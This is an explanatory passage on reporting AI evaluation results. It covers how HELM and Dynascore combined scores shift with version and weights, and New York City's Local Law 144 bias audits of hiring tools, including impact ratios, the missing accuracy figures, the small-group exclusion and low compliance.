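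Combined scores need to be reported with their date, version and weights. Dynascore's exchange rates change as models join its leaderboard. HELM and HELM Lite ranked each model by the share of other models it beat, which also depends on which models are included. Stanford CRFM switched to average scores in *HELM Capabilities* partly for this reason, and partly because a tiny score difference could reverse two models' order on a test and count as a full win.

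Even a plain average can change after publication. According to an erratum of 3 June 2026 to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a bug had left out the background passage from some questions in two of the tests. The corrected second version of the leaderboard has slightly different scores, but the original post still gives those from the first. Anyone who quotes a score needs to say which version it came from.

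### Hiring audits in New York City

Most benchmarks report accuracy but not fairness. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, led to published audits that cover bias and leave out accuracy. Employers who use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias no more than a year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the results. Many of these tools classify the text of applicants' résumés.

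The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate, the share of applicants the tool selected, for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scored above the median.

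These figures measure demographic parity. The law and the rules don't require the auditor to report accuracy, and they set no minimum impact ratio. Suppose two tools each select 150 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. One picks the best-qualified people of each sex, and the other draws names at random. Both select 25% of each sex, so their audits would report the same figures.

A practical reason for the omission is that an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so most applicants have no correct label. But auditors could ask experienced recruiters to rate a sample of applications without seeing the tool's decisions, then report how often the tool agreed with the recruiters for each group. The recruiters' prejudices would affect the result, as annotators' prejudices do in toxicity data, so selection rates would still be worth publishing.

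The rules usefully require a published summary to include the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown, which many research papers omit. They handle small groups less well, because an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 199 people. In an audit of 1,000, a group of 20 must stay in, although one more selection would change its rate by five points. A minimum number of people, together with a margin of error, would handle both cases better than a fixed percentage.

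A reporting rule also helps only if people follow it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Applicants therefore usually have no fairness or accuracy figures to look at. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law.
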